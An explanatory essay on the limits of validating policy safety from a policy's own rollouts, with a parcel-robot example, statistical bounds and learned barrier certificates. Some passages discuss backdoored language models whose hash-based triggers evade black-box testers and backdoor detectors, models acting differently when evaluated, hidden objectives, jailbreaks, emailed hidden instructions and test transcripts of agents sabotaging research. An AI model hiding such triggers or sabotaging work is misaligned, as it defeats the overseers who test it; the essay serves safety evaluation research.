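# Why validating safety properties on a policy's own rollouts overstates coverage

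## What a safety check on rollouts can claim

In machine learning and control engineering, a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Autopilots and warehouse robots follow policies, and a language model is itself a policy, since it picks the next piece of text based on the text so far. Many policies are now neural networks, and the large ones have too many parameters for anyone to prove much about them by analysing their weights. Developers instead run the policy, usually in simulation, and call it safe if it behaves well in enough runs.

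Running a large system is often the only practical way to check its safety, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of testing methods for software-controlled machines. But when a policy produces its own test runs, they consist mostly of situations that the policy tends to get into. They rarely include situations it seldom gets into, and may entirely miss those that only a different user, a different environment or an attacker would bring about. A clean record is therefore good evidence that the policy is safe in the situations it usually gets into, but poor evidence that it is safe in rare situations or in those that others would bring about.

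### A robot and a wet corridor

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including its position, its speed, which doors are open, and how slippery the floor is. The policy turns each state into a command to the motors. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state, recorded step by step. Here, each rollout is one delivery and lasts 200 steps.

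On each delivery the robot brakes once, on dry floor in front of the lift, and stops without trouble. A side corridor has a floor that is always wet. The robot cannot brake there, and it slides into the glass door at the far end. It takes the side corridor only when something blocks the main one, which happens on one delivery in 10,000.

The policy alone does not settle which states a rollout passes through. The probability of a particular run $\tau$, with states $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, is a product:

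$$P(\tau) = b(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $b$ is the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ is the policy, and $T$ describes how the surroundings respond. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* (2022) has the same formula without the middle factor, because its policies are deterministic. Only $\pi$ is part of the robot. If a building manager starts blocking the main corridor more often, the runs change even though the policy stays the same.

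Averaging over runs gives the *visitation distribution*, the share of time that the policy spends in each state when it starts from its usual starting states. For runs of $H$ steps,

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(s_t = s)$$

Theorists often give earlier steps more weight, as in *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021), but the plain average is enough here. Braking on the wet floor takes one step out of 200 in one delivery out of 10,000, so its probability is one in two million. Because that is above zero, the state is in the *support* of the distribution, the set of states with nonzero probability.

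### Three claims that sound alike

Let $c(s)$ be the probability that the policy fails when it acts in state $s$. For the robot, $c$ is 1 when the robot brakes on the wet floor and, for simplicity, 0 everywhere else. The robot stands still after a crash, so a run can fail only once.

The *on-policy failure rate* is how often the policy fails in the states it gets into by itself, under the conditions of the test:

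$$F_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,c(s)$$

This comes to one failure in two million steps or, multiplying by the 200 steps of a run, one in 10,000 deliveries.

The *shifted failure rate* is how often the same policy fails when some other distribution $q$ governs which states come up:

$$F_q = \sum_s q(s)\,c(s)$$

Suppose builders close the main corridor for a month, and half of all deliveries now go through the wet one and end in the glass door. The closure changes only the weights. The policy stays the same, and so does $c$, because the state already includes the condition of the floor.

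*Safety in every reachable state* involves no weights at all:

$$c(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in R$$

$R$ is the set of reachable states, which are the states that some permitted sequence of events can bring about, however unlikely in ordinary use. This claim is false for the robot, and was already false before the builders came.

A claim that a policy is safe in every reachable state has to specify which starting states and events are permitted. The running example in *Policy Validation* is a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches head on. When the two aircraft are only seconds apart, even the best possible policy cannot prevent every collision, because the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough. Engineers also sometimes test such systems against climb rates that may be beyond any aircraft. No policy can pass if the claim covers too many of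 these cases, but if it covers too few, passing is easy and shows little about safety.

Specialists treat these questions separately. Corso and colleagues define *falsification* as finding any disturbance that makes the system break its specification, and *failure probability estimation* as computing how often that happens when disturbances follow a given probability model. Their survey leaves out formal verification, which means proving that no disturbance causes a failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification, probability estimation and the analysis of reachable states as separate problems with separate algorithms. The everyday word "safe" blurs the difference because, as Corso and colleagues note, people call a system safe either when an adequate search has found no failure or when the estimated failure probability is below some threshold.

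The same distinction appears in work on software agents. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) write $V_T^{\pi}(s_0)$ for the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$, starting from $s_0$, reaches an unsafe state within $T$ steps. They define the worst case, $\sup_\pi V_T^{\pi}(s_0)$, as the upper limit of that probability over all policies that a safety filter allows. Like safety in every reachable state, this worst case replaces an average with a maximum, but the maximum is over policies with the environment's responses fixed, rather than over events with the policy fixed.

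### Rollouts get the on-policy rate right

There is nothing wrong with rollouts as a way of measuring the on-policy failure rate. Run the policy $n$ times from its usual starting states, and let $k_i$ be 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it does not. Each $k_i$ has expected value $H F_\pi$, the failure rate per run, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i\right] = H F_\pi$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average over many repetitions of the test. This holds for any $n$ and any failure rate, though when failures are rare, a single small test will usually give an estimate of zero.

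The mistake comes afterwards, when someone reads the number as a fact about $c$ in some particular state. Every term in the sum for $F_\pi$ is zero or positive, so no single term can exceed the total, and it follows that

$$c(s) \le \frac{F_\pi}{d_\pi(s)}$$

Suppose testers know for certain that the robot fails on at most one delivery in 1,000. Braking on dry floor happens on every delivery, so the inequality caps its failure probability at one in 1,000, which is worth knowing. Braking on the wet floor happens on only one delivery in 10,000, so its cap is 10. A probability can never exceed 1, so the testers have learned nothing about the wet corridor. Even if they knew the robot's exact failure rate, one in 10,000, the cap would be 1, which is still uninformative.

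A safety claim applies to a set of states, and *coverage* is the part of that set that the evidence tells us about. The robot's deliveries cover the dry floor well but don't cover the wet floor at all, and the single figure at the end of the test doesn't show this difference.

The aircraft example shows how much a collision rate can change when only the starting states change. In *Policy Validation*, 10,000 simulated encounters that began 40 seconds before the potential collision produced three collisions. With the same policy, 50,000 encounters that began 20 seconds before produced 246. The rate was roughly sixteen times higher, though this comparison relies on only three collisions in the first set. Both rates are valid on-policy estimates, but neither is a good predictor of the other.

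People can also make the opposite mistake and quote a high failure rate on hard prompts as the everyday rate. Developers often test language models on prompts chosen because they tend to cause trouble. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that these suites stress a model in situations that ordinary traffic almost never contains, and that they are a weak basis for forecasting how often it will misbehave in use.

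### The same vocabulary for language models

For a language model, the state is the context so far together with its tools and environment, and the action is the next output. Papers differ in how much output they count as one action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the action as a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and the state as the prompt plus the tokens already written. The next state is the old one with a token added, so all the randomness in a reply comes from the model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's description of its own models, defines the action as one whole completion, which may include a tool request. The state is the content of the context window, including the instructions, earlier conversation and tool results.

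An agent's state can include more than the text of its conversation. *AgentRL* (2025) splits the state into the context and the state of the environment. The same delete command, issued after the same conversation, can destroy either a scratch copy or a company's only records, depending on what is in the file system. A test reproduces the state only if it reproduces both the conversation and the file system.

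A single reply is also only one sample from the many a model could give. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that when a model refuses a harmful request, this shows only that this particular continuation was safe. Two models may both refuse even though one assigns far more probability to harmful alternatives.

*On-policy evaluation* tests a policy on rollouts it produced itself, while off-policy evaluation uses behaviour from another source. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) defines the two for language models. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts. An on-policy test draws from $\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, where the model under test writes the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. An off-policy test draws from $\rho(x)\,q(y \mid x)$, where the answers come from a fixed dataset. Razeghi reasonably favours on-policy testing, since a fixed dataset cannot show how often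 a model would ask for clarification or refuse.

But the prompt distribution $\rho$ is the same in both expressions, and it comes from outside the model. Calling a test on-policy means that the model being tested wrote the answers. It does not establish that the prompts resemble the ones users will send, let alone the ones an attacker will.

Razeghi bounds the error from using the wrong answers by the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. The same reasoning applies to the wrong prompts or the wrong building. For a yes-or-no failure, the failure rates per run under two distributions can differ by at most that distance. During the builders' month, the share of deliveries through the wet corridor rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, a distance of 0.4999, and the failure rate rises by the same amount. An on-policy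 failure rate therefore carries over to new conditions when they have been shown to be close to the old ones, but rollouts from the old conditions cannot show this.

A check on long conversations can combine on-policy and off-policy text. Williams and colleagues take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let a new model write the next reply. Only that reply is on-policy, and they describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) moves further from ordinary use. It takes 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, cuts each one shortly before a message that shows the misconduct, and has the model under test continue as if the earlier turns were its own. Starting the model in such a state is useful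 because it might almost never get there unaided.

### Rare states and adversarially reachable states

There are two quite different reasons why a dangerous state may be missing from a test, and they call for different responses.

A *rare* state, such as the wet corridor, has a small probability under ordinary use. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives a less artificial case, a simulated humanoid trained only to stay on its feet. After 300,000 episodes of training, it still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes when its starting postures were drawn from the usual distribution. Rare states do turn up if the policy runs for long enough, and because their probability is a definite quantity, one can multiply it by the volume of use. A fleet of robots making 20,000 deliveries a day would average two collisions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model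 Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs that are rare for a supposedly safe model would still occur at the scale of a real deployment.

An *adversarially reachable* state is one that somebody can bring about on purpose. If the door to the wet corridor were instead locked throughout the tests, the robot would enter that corridor with probability zero. The state would lie outside the support, and a million more test deliveries would not reveal it. But if somebody who wants the parcels then props the door open and blocks the main corridor with a trolley, the next delivery will almost certainly go down the wet corridor.

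The two categories overlap, since a thief with a trolley can also exploit the unlocked corridor. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note more generally that rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially if an adversary chooses the shift. Their example is the jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get a model past its safety training. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, models the same pattern formally. In that model, unsafe behaviour has a small probability $\varepsilon$ under the evaluation distribution and a larger one, $\delta$, in deployment. Srivastava uses it to derive limits on what any outside tester can infer.

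When a language model's rollouts have exactly zero probability of reaching some state, the cause is usually the test setup. The model ordinarily gives every possible next token some probability, so few replies are strictly impossible unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. But if the test gives an agent no email account, no rollout contains a state in which the agent has just received a stranger's email with hidden instructions, even though a single message may put it in that state after release.

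A state that an adversary can reach may have no stable probability to estimate. How often it occurs depends on who is trying to reach it, how much they know and what they stand to gain, and it can rise suddenly when somebody publishes a working attack. It is more useful to know whether anyone can get the policy into that state and what the policy does there.

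## Three ways clean rollouts come to say too much

Suppose testers run the parcel robot for 3,000 deliveries, with the side corridor open, and it never crashes. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000 deliveries, so it had about a 74% chance of a clean record. People can read too much into such a record for three reasons. The test may be too short to show a rare failure. It may be unable to reach the states that matter, however long it runs. The policy or its surroundings may also change after the test.

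### Too few runs

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails, and suppose that the runs are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, so the tester can rule out the values of $p$ that would take too much. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest value that survives, $p_u$, satisfies

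$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a guide to small clinical trials, has the same formula for a trial in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, which gives the *rule of three*:

$$p_u \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

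The 3,000 clean deliveries therefore put the crash rate at no more than about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would finish without a crash.

The bound is correct here, since the robot's true crash rate is a tenth of it, but it would be wrong to report that the robot does not crash. Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect that never appeared in the trials may still exist, and that $3/n$ is the upper limit on its risk. Regulators also use $3/n$ to assign a frequency to side effects that first turn up after approval, which can make them look more common than they are. A short test gives a high upper limit however safe the drug or robot is.

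A tester can also ask how long a test must be to reveal a failure of a given rate $\varepsilon$. The probability of missing it in $m$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. To push this below some small $\eta$, it is enough that

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Srivastava works this out for a failure rate of one in 1,000. The failure first appears after 1,000 runs on average, but the tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. For the robot, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 deliveries. The fleet in the previous section, at 20,000 deliveries a day, would make that many in a day and a half.

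The gap between testing and use is far wider for language models. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). A clean record on 1,000 queries bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, which could still mean three million failures a day at a billion daily queries. Repeating the same queries can be enough to reveal failures that a single pass misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

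The runs must also be independent draws from the distribution the claim covers. Three thousand replies to one prompt support a claim only about that prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) set out to bound the failure rate on a single prompt. They use a stricter, two-sided version of the calculation, which gives an upper limit of about $5.3/n$ at 99% confidence when none of the $n$ runs fails. The lower limit stays at zero until a failure appears, so a clean record cannot distinguish a model that cannot fail on the prompt from one that fails very rarely.

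A tester can learn more from a small set of prompts by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output, convert these probabilities into scores, and fit a straight line through the ten highest. By extending the line, they use test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This improves on the rule of three but adds the assumption that the line continues beyond the data. It also requires the prompts in deployment to come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

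### States that the test cannot reach

More runs provide no information about a state that the test cannot reach, as with the locked corridor in the previous section. Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026) turns this into a general argument about two policies.

Call everything that has happened so far in a run its *history*, and let $B$ be a set of histories that can occur in deployment but never in the test. Take a policy that is safe everywhere. Now build another that copies it on every history the test can reach, and fails on $B$. Under test, runs of both policies begin in the same way. The policies choose their next actions with the same probabilities and the environment responds in the same way, so the next history has the same distribution too, and so on to the end of the run. It follows that for any rule that passes or fails a policy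 on the basis of its transcripts,

$$\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}) = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \pi_{\text{unsafe}})$$

The number of runs does not appear in this equation. If the wheels never lock on a dry floor, three million deliveries with the door locked cannot show whether a robot would ease off its brakes if they did. The rule of three still holds, but it bounds only the crash rate with the door locked. If half of all deployment runs then enter $B$, the unsafe policy fails on half of all runs.

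In Bayesian terms, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Here the evidence is equally probable under both, so a tester who thought the safe policy was ten times as likely as the other before the test should still think so afterward.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that respond to signs of being evaluated. Its result explicitly assumes that the hypothesis space includes models that agree throughout the test and diverge elsewhere. A related problem was studied earlier in *domain adaptation*, the study of learning from one source of data for use on another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues, describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the training inputs, yet reweighting the data to match its intended use greatly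 helps on one task and badly hurts on the other.

When the test can reach $B$, but only with probability $\varepsilon$ per episode, Liu's abstract puts the number of episodes needed for reliable detection at no less than the order of $1/\varepsilon$, in line with the calculation above. Srivastava instead asks how far off an estimate of deployment risk must be. The setting is a model with a *trigger set* of inputs that cause unsafe behaviour, and the symbols are as follows:

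- $m$ is the number of queries that the tester makes.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability that an input from the evaluation distribution is in the trigger set.
- $\delta$ is the smallest probability that an input in deployment is in the trigger set, and it is larger than $\varepsilon$.
- $L$ is the difference between the model's expected loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs, where loss runs from 0 to 1.
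- $R$ is the model's true expected loss in deployment, and $\hat{R}$ is the tester's estimate of it.

A *passive* tester draws queries at random from the evaluation distribution. For any method of estimation, the expected error on the worse of two models, one safe and one unsafe, is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{R} - R| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is a lower bound on the probability that all $m$ queries miss the trigger set, in which case the tester sees the same evidence from both models. The models' true risks differ by at least $\delta L$. If the tester cannot tell the models apart, their estimate will be on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time. Each such estimate is off by at least half the gap, which gives the factor of a quarter.

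For the robot, let each delivery count as a query, with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $m = 3{,}000$ and $L = 1$, and let $\delta = 0.5$ for the month of building work. The bound is then about 0.09. Any formula the testers use to predict that month's crash rate will be off by at least nine percentage points on average, either for this robot or for one that can brake on wet floors.

An *adaptive* tester may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, and need not stay within the evaluation distribution. Srivastava's bound for this tester is

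$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{R} - R| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, the lower bound on the error comes to 0.0000175, about 5,000 times smaller. The difference comes from how Srivastava hides the trigger set from a tester who can query any input. A hash function assigns every input a number that behaves as if random, and the inputs with the lowest numbers form the trigger set. Earlier answers then give no clue to where the next trigger is, so each new query hits one with probability $\varepsilon$ however the tester chooses it. On average over the possible hash functions, deployment inputs also hit the trigger set with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever their distribution. The gap in risk therefore shrinks from $\delta L$ to $\varepsilon L$, and the lower bound on the error shrinks with it.

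So the adaptive bound does not show that a tester who searches for large deployment risks must miss them. Srivastava needs a secret key to recover a large gap. In a further construction, every input is a pair of numbers, and the model fails only if a hidden function turns one into the other. Whoever holds the key can produce such pairs at will, but a tester without it would almost never find one. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to compute the hidden function. It fits a deliberately planted backdoor much better than a wet floor, which anyone can find by opening a door.

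### Conditions that change after the test

New users or a new environment change how often each state comes up, so the shifted failure rate $F_q$ replaces the on-policy rate $F_\pi$. As long as the probability of failure in each state, $c(s)$, stays the same,

$$F_q = \sum_s q(s)\,c(s) = \sum_s \frac{q(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\,d_\pi(s)\,c(s) \;\le\; w\,F_\pi, \qquad w = \max_{s:\,q(s)>0}\frac{q(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

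The *density ratio* $q(s)/d_\pi(s)$ is how many times more common a state is under $q$ than under $d_\pi$, and $w$ is its largest value. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) derives the same inequality for a classifier whose inputs come from a new distribution. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by the length of a run gives a bound on failures per run.

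After 3,000 clean runs, the measured upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If no state becomes more than ten times as common under the new conditions, the bound rises to 1%, which may be good enough. If some states become 1,000 times as common, the bound is 100%, so the clean runs no longer limit the failure rate. If the new conditions include states that the test never visited, the ratio of new to old frequency requires dividing by zero, and there is no bound.

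The inequality can't be tightened without more information. During the building work, braking on the wet floor becomes 5,000 times as common. Multiplying the robot's true crash rate of one in 10,000 by 5,000 gives 50%, which is exactly the crash rate during the work, because every failure occurs in the state whose frequency rose most. To guarantee a rate below $r$ after such a shift, testers need about $3w/r$ clean runs, or 1.5 million for a 1% guarantee with $w = 5{,}000$.

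Reinforcement learning theorists use the same ratio to decide whether old data is good enough to learn from. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to measure the mismatch between the data and the states and actions of the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a nearly optimal policy can be learned from a large enough dataset when the ratio is finite. If the ratio is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to outperform the policy that collected the data.

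Testers can sometimes bound the overall failure rate even when they cannot bound what happens in unvisited states. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) assumes only that most of the new distribution lies within the old support, and keeps a separate term for the rest. Similarly, testers can compute $w$ over the visited states alone and add the probability that a run enters an unvisited one. If they know that at most 2% of new runs will do so, those states can add at most two percentage points to the failure rate. To know that figure, they need some information about the new conditions, which the old rollouts do not contain.

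An update to the policy is harder to handle, because it changes $c$ as well as the distribution. The same physical state may have been safe only because the old policy braked early there. One remedy is to compare whole runs. In the formula for the probability of a run, the starting distribution $b$ and the environment $T$ are the same before and after the update, so they cancel:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

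The largest value of this ratio bounds how far the update can multiply the failure rate, but small changes in token probabilities compound. If a new language model makes each token of a 500-token reply just 2% more likely than the old model did, the whole reply becomes about 20,000 times as likely. Even changing a sampling setting changes the policy. One such setting, temperature, controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one prompt at two temperatures, they saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

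Old logs still have some use after a model update. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the new model on logged inputs, with the same random seeds, to find where it first departs from the log. If it never does and nothing else has changed, the logged outcome still holds. If it departs into states that the log does not cover, the outcome could be anything. Suppose the new model follows the log in 70% of episodes, all harmless, and enters uncovered states in the other 30%. Its harm rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 30%, a range as wide as the probability of the unseen part. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) builds this limit into its definition of a reliability certificate, which must specify the mix of tasks, the model versions and the system arrangement that produced it, and which applies only to those.

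### Assumptions that link tested states to untested ones

The impossibility results describe worst cases. Liu's unsafe policy exists only if the policy class allows behaviour on $B$ to vary freely, and Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Pagnoni and colleagues make a related complaint about another hardness theorem, in domain adaptation. Its proof relies on an example whose labels are in effect coin flips. No algorithm could learn that example efficiently even without a change of distribution, so the theorem is weak evidence about problems that are learnable without one.

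Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so a robot that has stopped cleanly in front of 3,000 slightly different lifts will probably stop in front of the next one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) discusses evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. If they do, training is unlikely to produce a policy that behaves well everywhere except on some odd set $B$. But the paper also explains that this preference helps only when the truth is simple in a similar sense. The simplest rule that fits the robot's experience is to brake in the same way everywhere. The robot follows that rule at the glass door too and goes through it, so its behaviour generalises without remaining safe.

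The theorems therefore allow reasonable confidence about untested states, but it has to come from something besides the clean record. Liu calls the premises that supply it *bridge assumptions*. Testers can reduce the need for them by extending the test to the untested states, as adversarial search aims to do. Otherwise, they have to defend a specific assumption.

One candidate is smoothness, the assumption that similar states have similar failure probabilities. If $c$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states, then a tested state $s$ limits what can happen in a nearby state $s'$:

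$$c(s') \le c(s) + K\,\text{dist}(s,s')$$

Suppose the robot never fails on floors with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and engineers know that each drop of 0.01 adds at most three percentage points to its failure probability. On a floor at 0.55, the failure probability is then at most 15%. On a wet floor at 0.2, the calculated limit is above 100%, so the assumption is useful only for floors with friction close to 0.6. For language models, it is hard even to choose how to measure the distance between queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* finds that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a small change in wording or meaning does not guarantee a small change in risk.

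Restrictions on structure remove the unsafe twin from the set of possible policies. If the robot's braking command depends only on its speed, testing it at every speed establishes what command it will send in any corridor, locked or not, though not what happens on the floor as a result. Methods for finding backdoors in neural networks also rely on structure. Some look for trigger inputs that form a cluster in the network's internal activations, and others assume that small changes to an input will disturb the trigger. Srivastava's hash-based trigger defeats both by design. A developer who relies on such a method therefore needs a reason to think the real danger has the structure the method assumes.

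Evidence from inside the model can distinguish two policies that behave identically in testing, since their weights must differ somewhere. Srivastava analyses a *probe*, a classifier that uses the model's internals to flag inputs that activate the trigger. If the probe catches 90% of trigger inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the others, then by Srivastava's formula about 62,000 samples each from deployment and evaluation are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That number does not grow as triggers become rarer in the test. But the tester must know how accurate the probe is and must have samples from deployment, which are usually unavailable before release. The formula also understates the number of samples needed, because its proof treats every sample as informative about the loss on flagged inputs, when only the flagged samples are.

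A more ambitious approach is to calculate the probability of a rare failure from the network itself. Wu and Hilton fitted a probability distribution to the output scores of small language models and extrapolated into its tail, which worked better than plain sampling but worse than searching for inputs that produce the rare output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) works from the network's weights, in wide networks whose weights are random. Its method still needs adapting to trained networks, whose weights have structure from training.

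Some safety claims need more of this than others. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow properties with moderate consequences, such as demographic bias. It denies that they can establish the absence of hidden objectives, and it does not consider interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, mature enough to do so alone. This division is sensible because developers can usually discover and correct an error in a bias test's assumptions while the system is in use, whereas a hidden objective may first become apparent through an irreversible failure.

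A developer can also try to use past experience to establish the link between evaluation results and live results. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that an evaluation can replace a live experiment only if its results have predicted live results for comparable changes in the past, and only while developers can keep checking that relationship after release. In its worked example, which uses data from the website Upworthy, the evaluation was precise but only weakly related to the live outcome, and the resulting rule approved no changes. The approach is hard to apply to catastrophic failures because it relies on a track record, and developers hope never to have one for such failures.

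## Learned certificates that hold on rollouts and fail elsewhere

Control engineers have long used *certificates* to make claims about states that nobody has tested. A certificate is a function that gives every state a number, and it proves the system safe if those numbers meet certain conditions. Designing one by hand takes skill and luck, so researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates for robots, and some have begun to build certificates for tool-using AI agents. But they usually train and test these networks on sampled states or rollouts, which doesn't show that the conditions hold in the states they didn't sample.

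### Why the conditions must hold at every state

A *barrier function* $h$ is a certificate that a system never enters an unsafe state. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps. For a fixed policy that takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$, they become

$$h(s) < 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state } s$$

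$$h(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ with } h(s) \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. Call these the *separation condition* and the *step condition*. If a run starts where $h$ is zero or more, the step condition keeps $h$ at zero or more in the next state, then in the one after that, and so on for ever. By the separation condition, none of those states is unsafe. Nobody has to simulate the future, because the argument only ever looks one step ahead.

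The proof applies the step condition at every state a run reaches, and nobody knows in advance which states those will be. Suppose an engineer defines $h$ for the parcel robot as the distance to the next obstacle minus the distance the robot needs to stop on dry floor. At two metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it needs 0.34 metres to stop. The policy starts braking half a metre from the obstacle, where $h$ is 0.16, and $h$ is still 0.16 once the robot has stopped. With $\alpha = 1$, the step condition holds at all 600,000 states in the 3,000 clean deliveries. On the wet floor, where the coefficient is 0.2, the robot needs 1.02 metres. It again starts braking with $h$ at 0.16, but it ends the step in the glass door with $h$ below zero. The step condition fails at this one state, so the proof fails for every run that passes through it.

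The step condition has to hold only at states the system can reach. Engineers rarely know exactly which states those are, so they require the condition throughout a region sure to contain them.

A *Lyapunov function* certifies that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at a target state, such as standing upright. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path of the system. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) compare it to energy in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, since a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. Here too, if the function fails to decrease at even one state, the system may get stuck or turn back there.

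### How training replaces "every" with an average

A neural network cannot learn from infinitely many conditions at once. Dawson and colleagues describe the usual workaround. The trainer picks $N$ states at random, measures the amount $v(s_j)$ by which the network breaks a condition at each one, and minimises the average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\big(v(s_j),\,0\big)$$

A state outside the sample adds nothing to this penalty, however badly the network breaks the condition there. Even a large violation at one sampled state barely changes an average over thousands. If the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at all $N$ sampled states, but this is only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid, as noted in the survey.

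The survey's first example, a pendulum, uses 10,000 training states drawn evenly from the whole state space. If the finished network also passed on 10,000 fresh states, violations could still occupy up to 0.03% of the space, by the rule of three from the previous section. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so that is at most a square with sides 1.7% as long as the full range. Another of the survey's examples is a spacecraft with six state variables, where 0.03% of the volume is enough for a six-dimensional cube spanning 26% of each variable's range.

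Violations can also lie in thin layers that take up almost no volume, so uniform sampling can miss them. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) gives this reason for adding training states found by following the gradient towards larger violations.

Recent work still uses sampling. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a vehicle may act only where the learned barrier exceeds a safety margin, which is the smallest one at which no held-out state is wrongly classed as safe. The held-out states determine only this one number, so the rule of three still bounds the error rate for states drawn in the same way. But the safety labels come from manoeuvres simulated in a learned model of the vehicle, so an error in that model can make both the barrier and its test wrong.

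### What a set of rollouts guarantees

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, worked out what a certificate guarantees when its training data are whole rollouts. They draw $n$ starting states from a distribution $D$, run the system from each, and look for a function that meets the certificate conditions, with a margin to spare, at every moment of all $n$ runs. The error of this function is the probability that it breaks a condition at some point in a new run:

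$$\text{err} = \Pr_{s_1 \sim D}\big(\text{a condition fails somewhere on the run from } s_1\big)$$

They prove that, with high probability, this error is at most on the order of $k/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the effective number of parameters in the function. The bound from the rule of three also shrinks as $1/n$. The extra factor $k$ appears because the same runs were also used to fit the function, and a function with more parameters can more easily fit those runs without being right about others.

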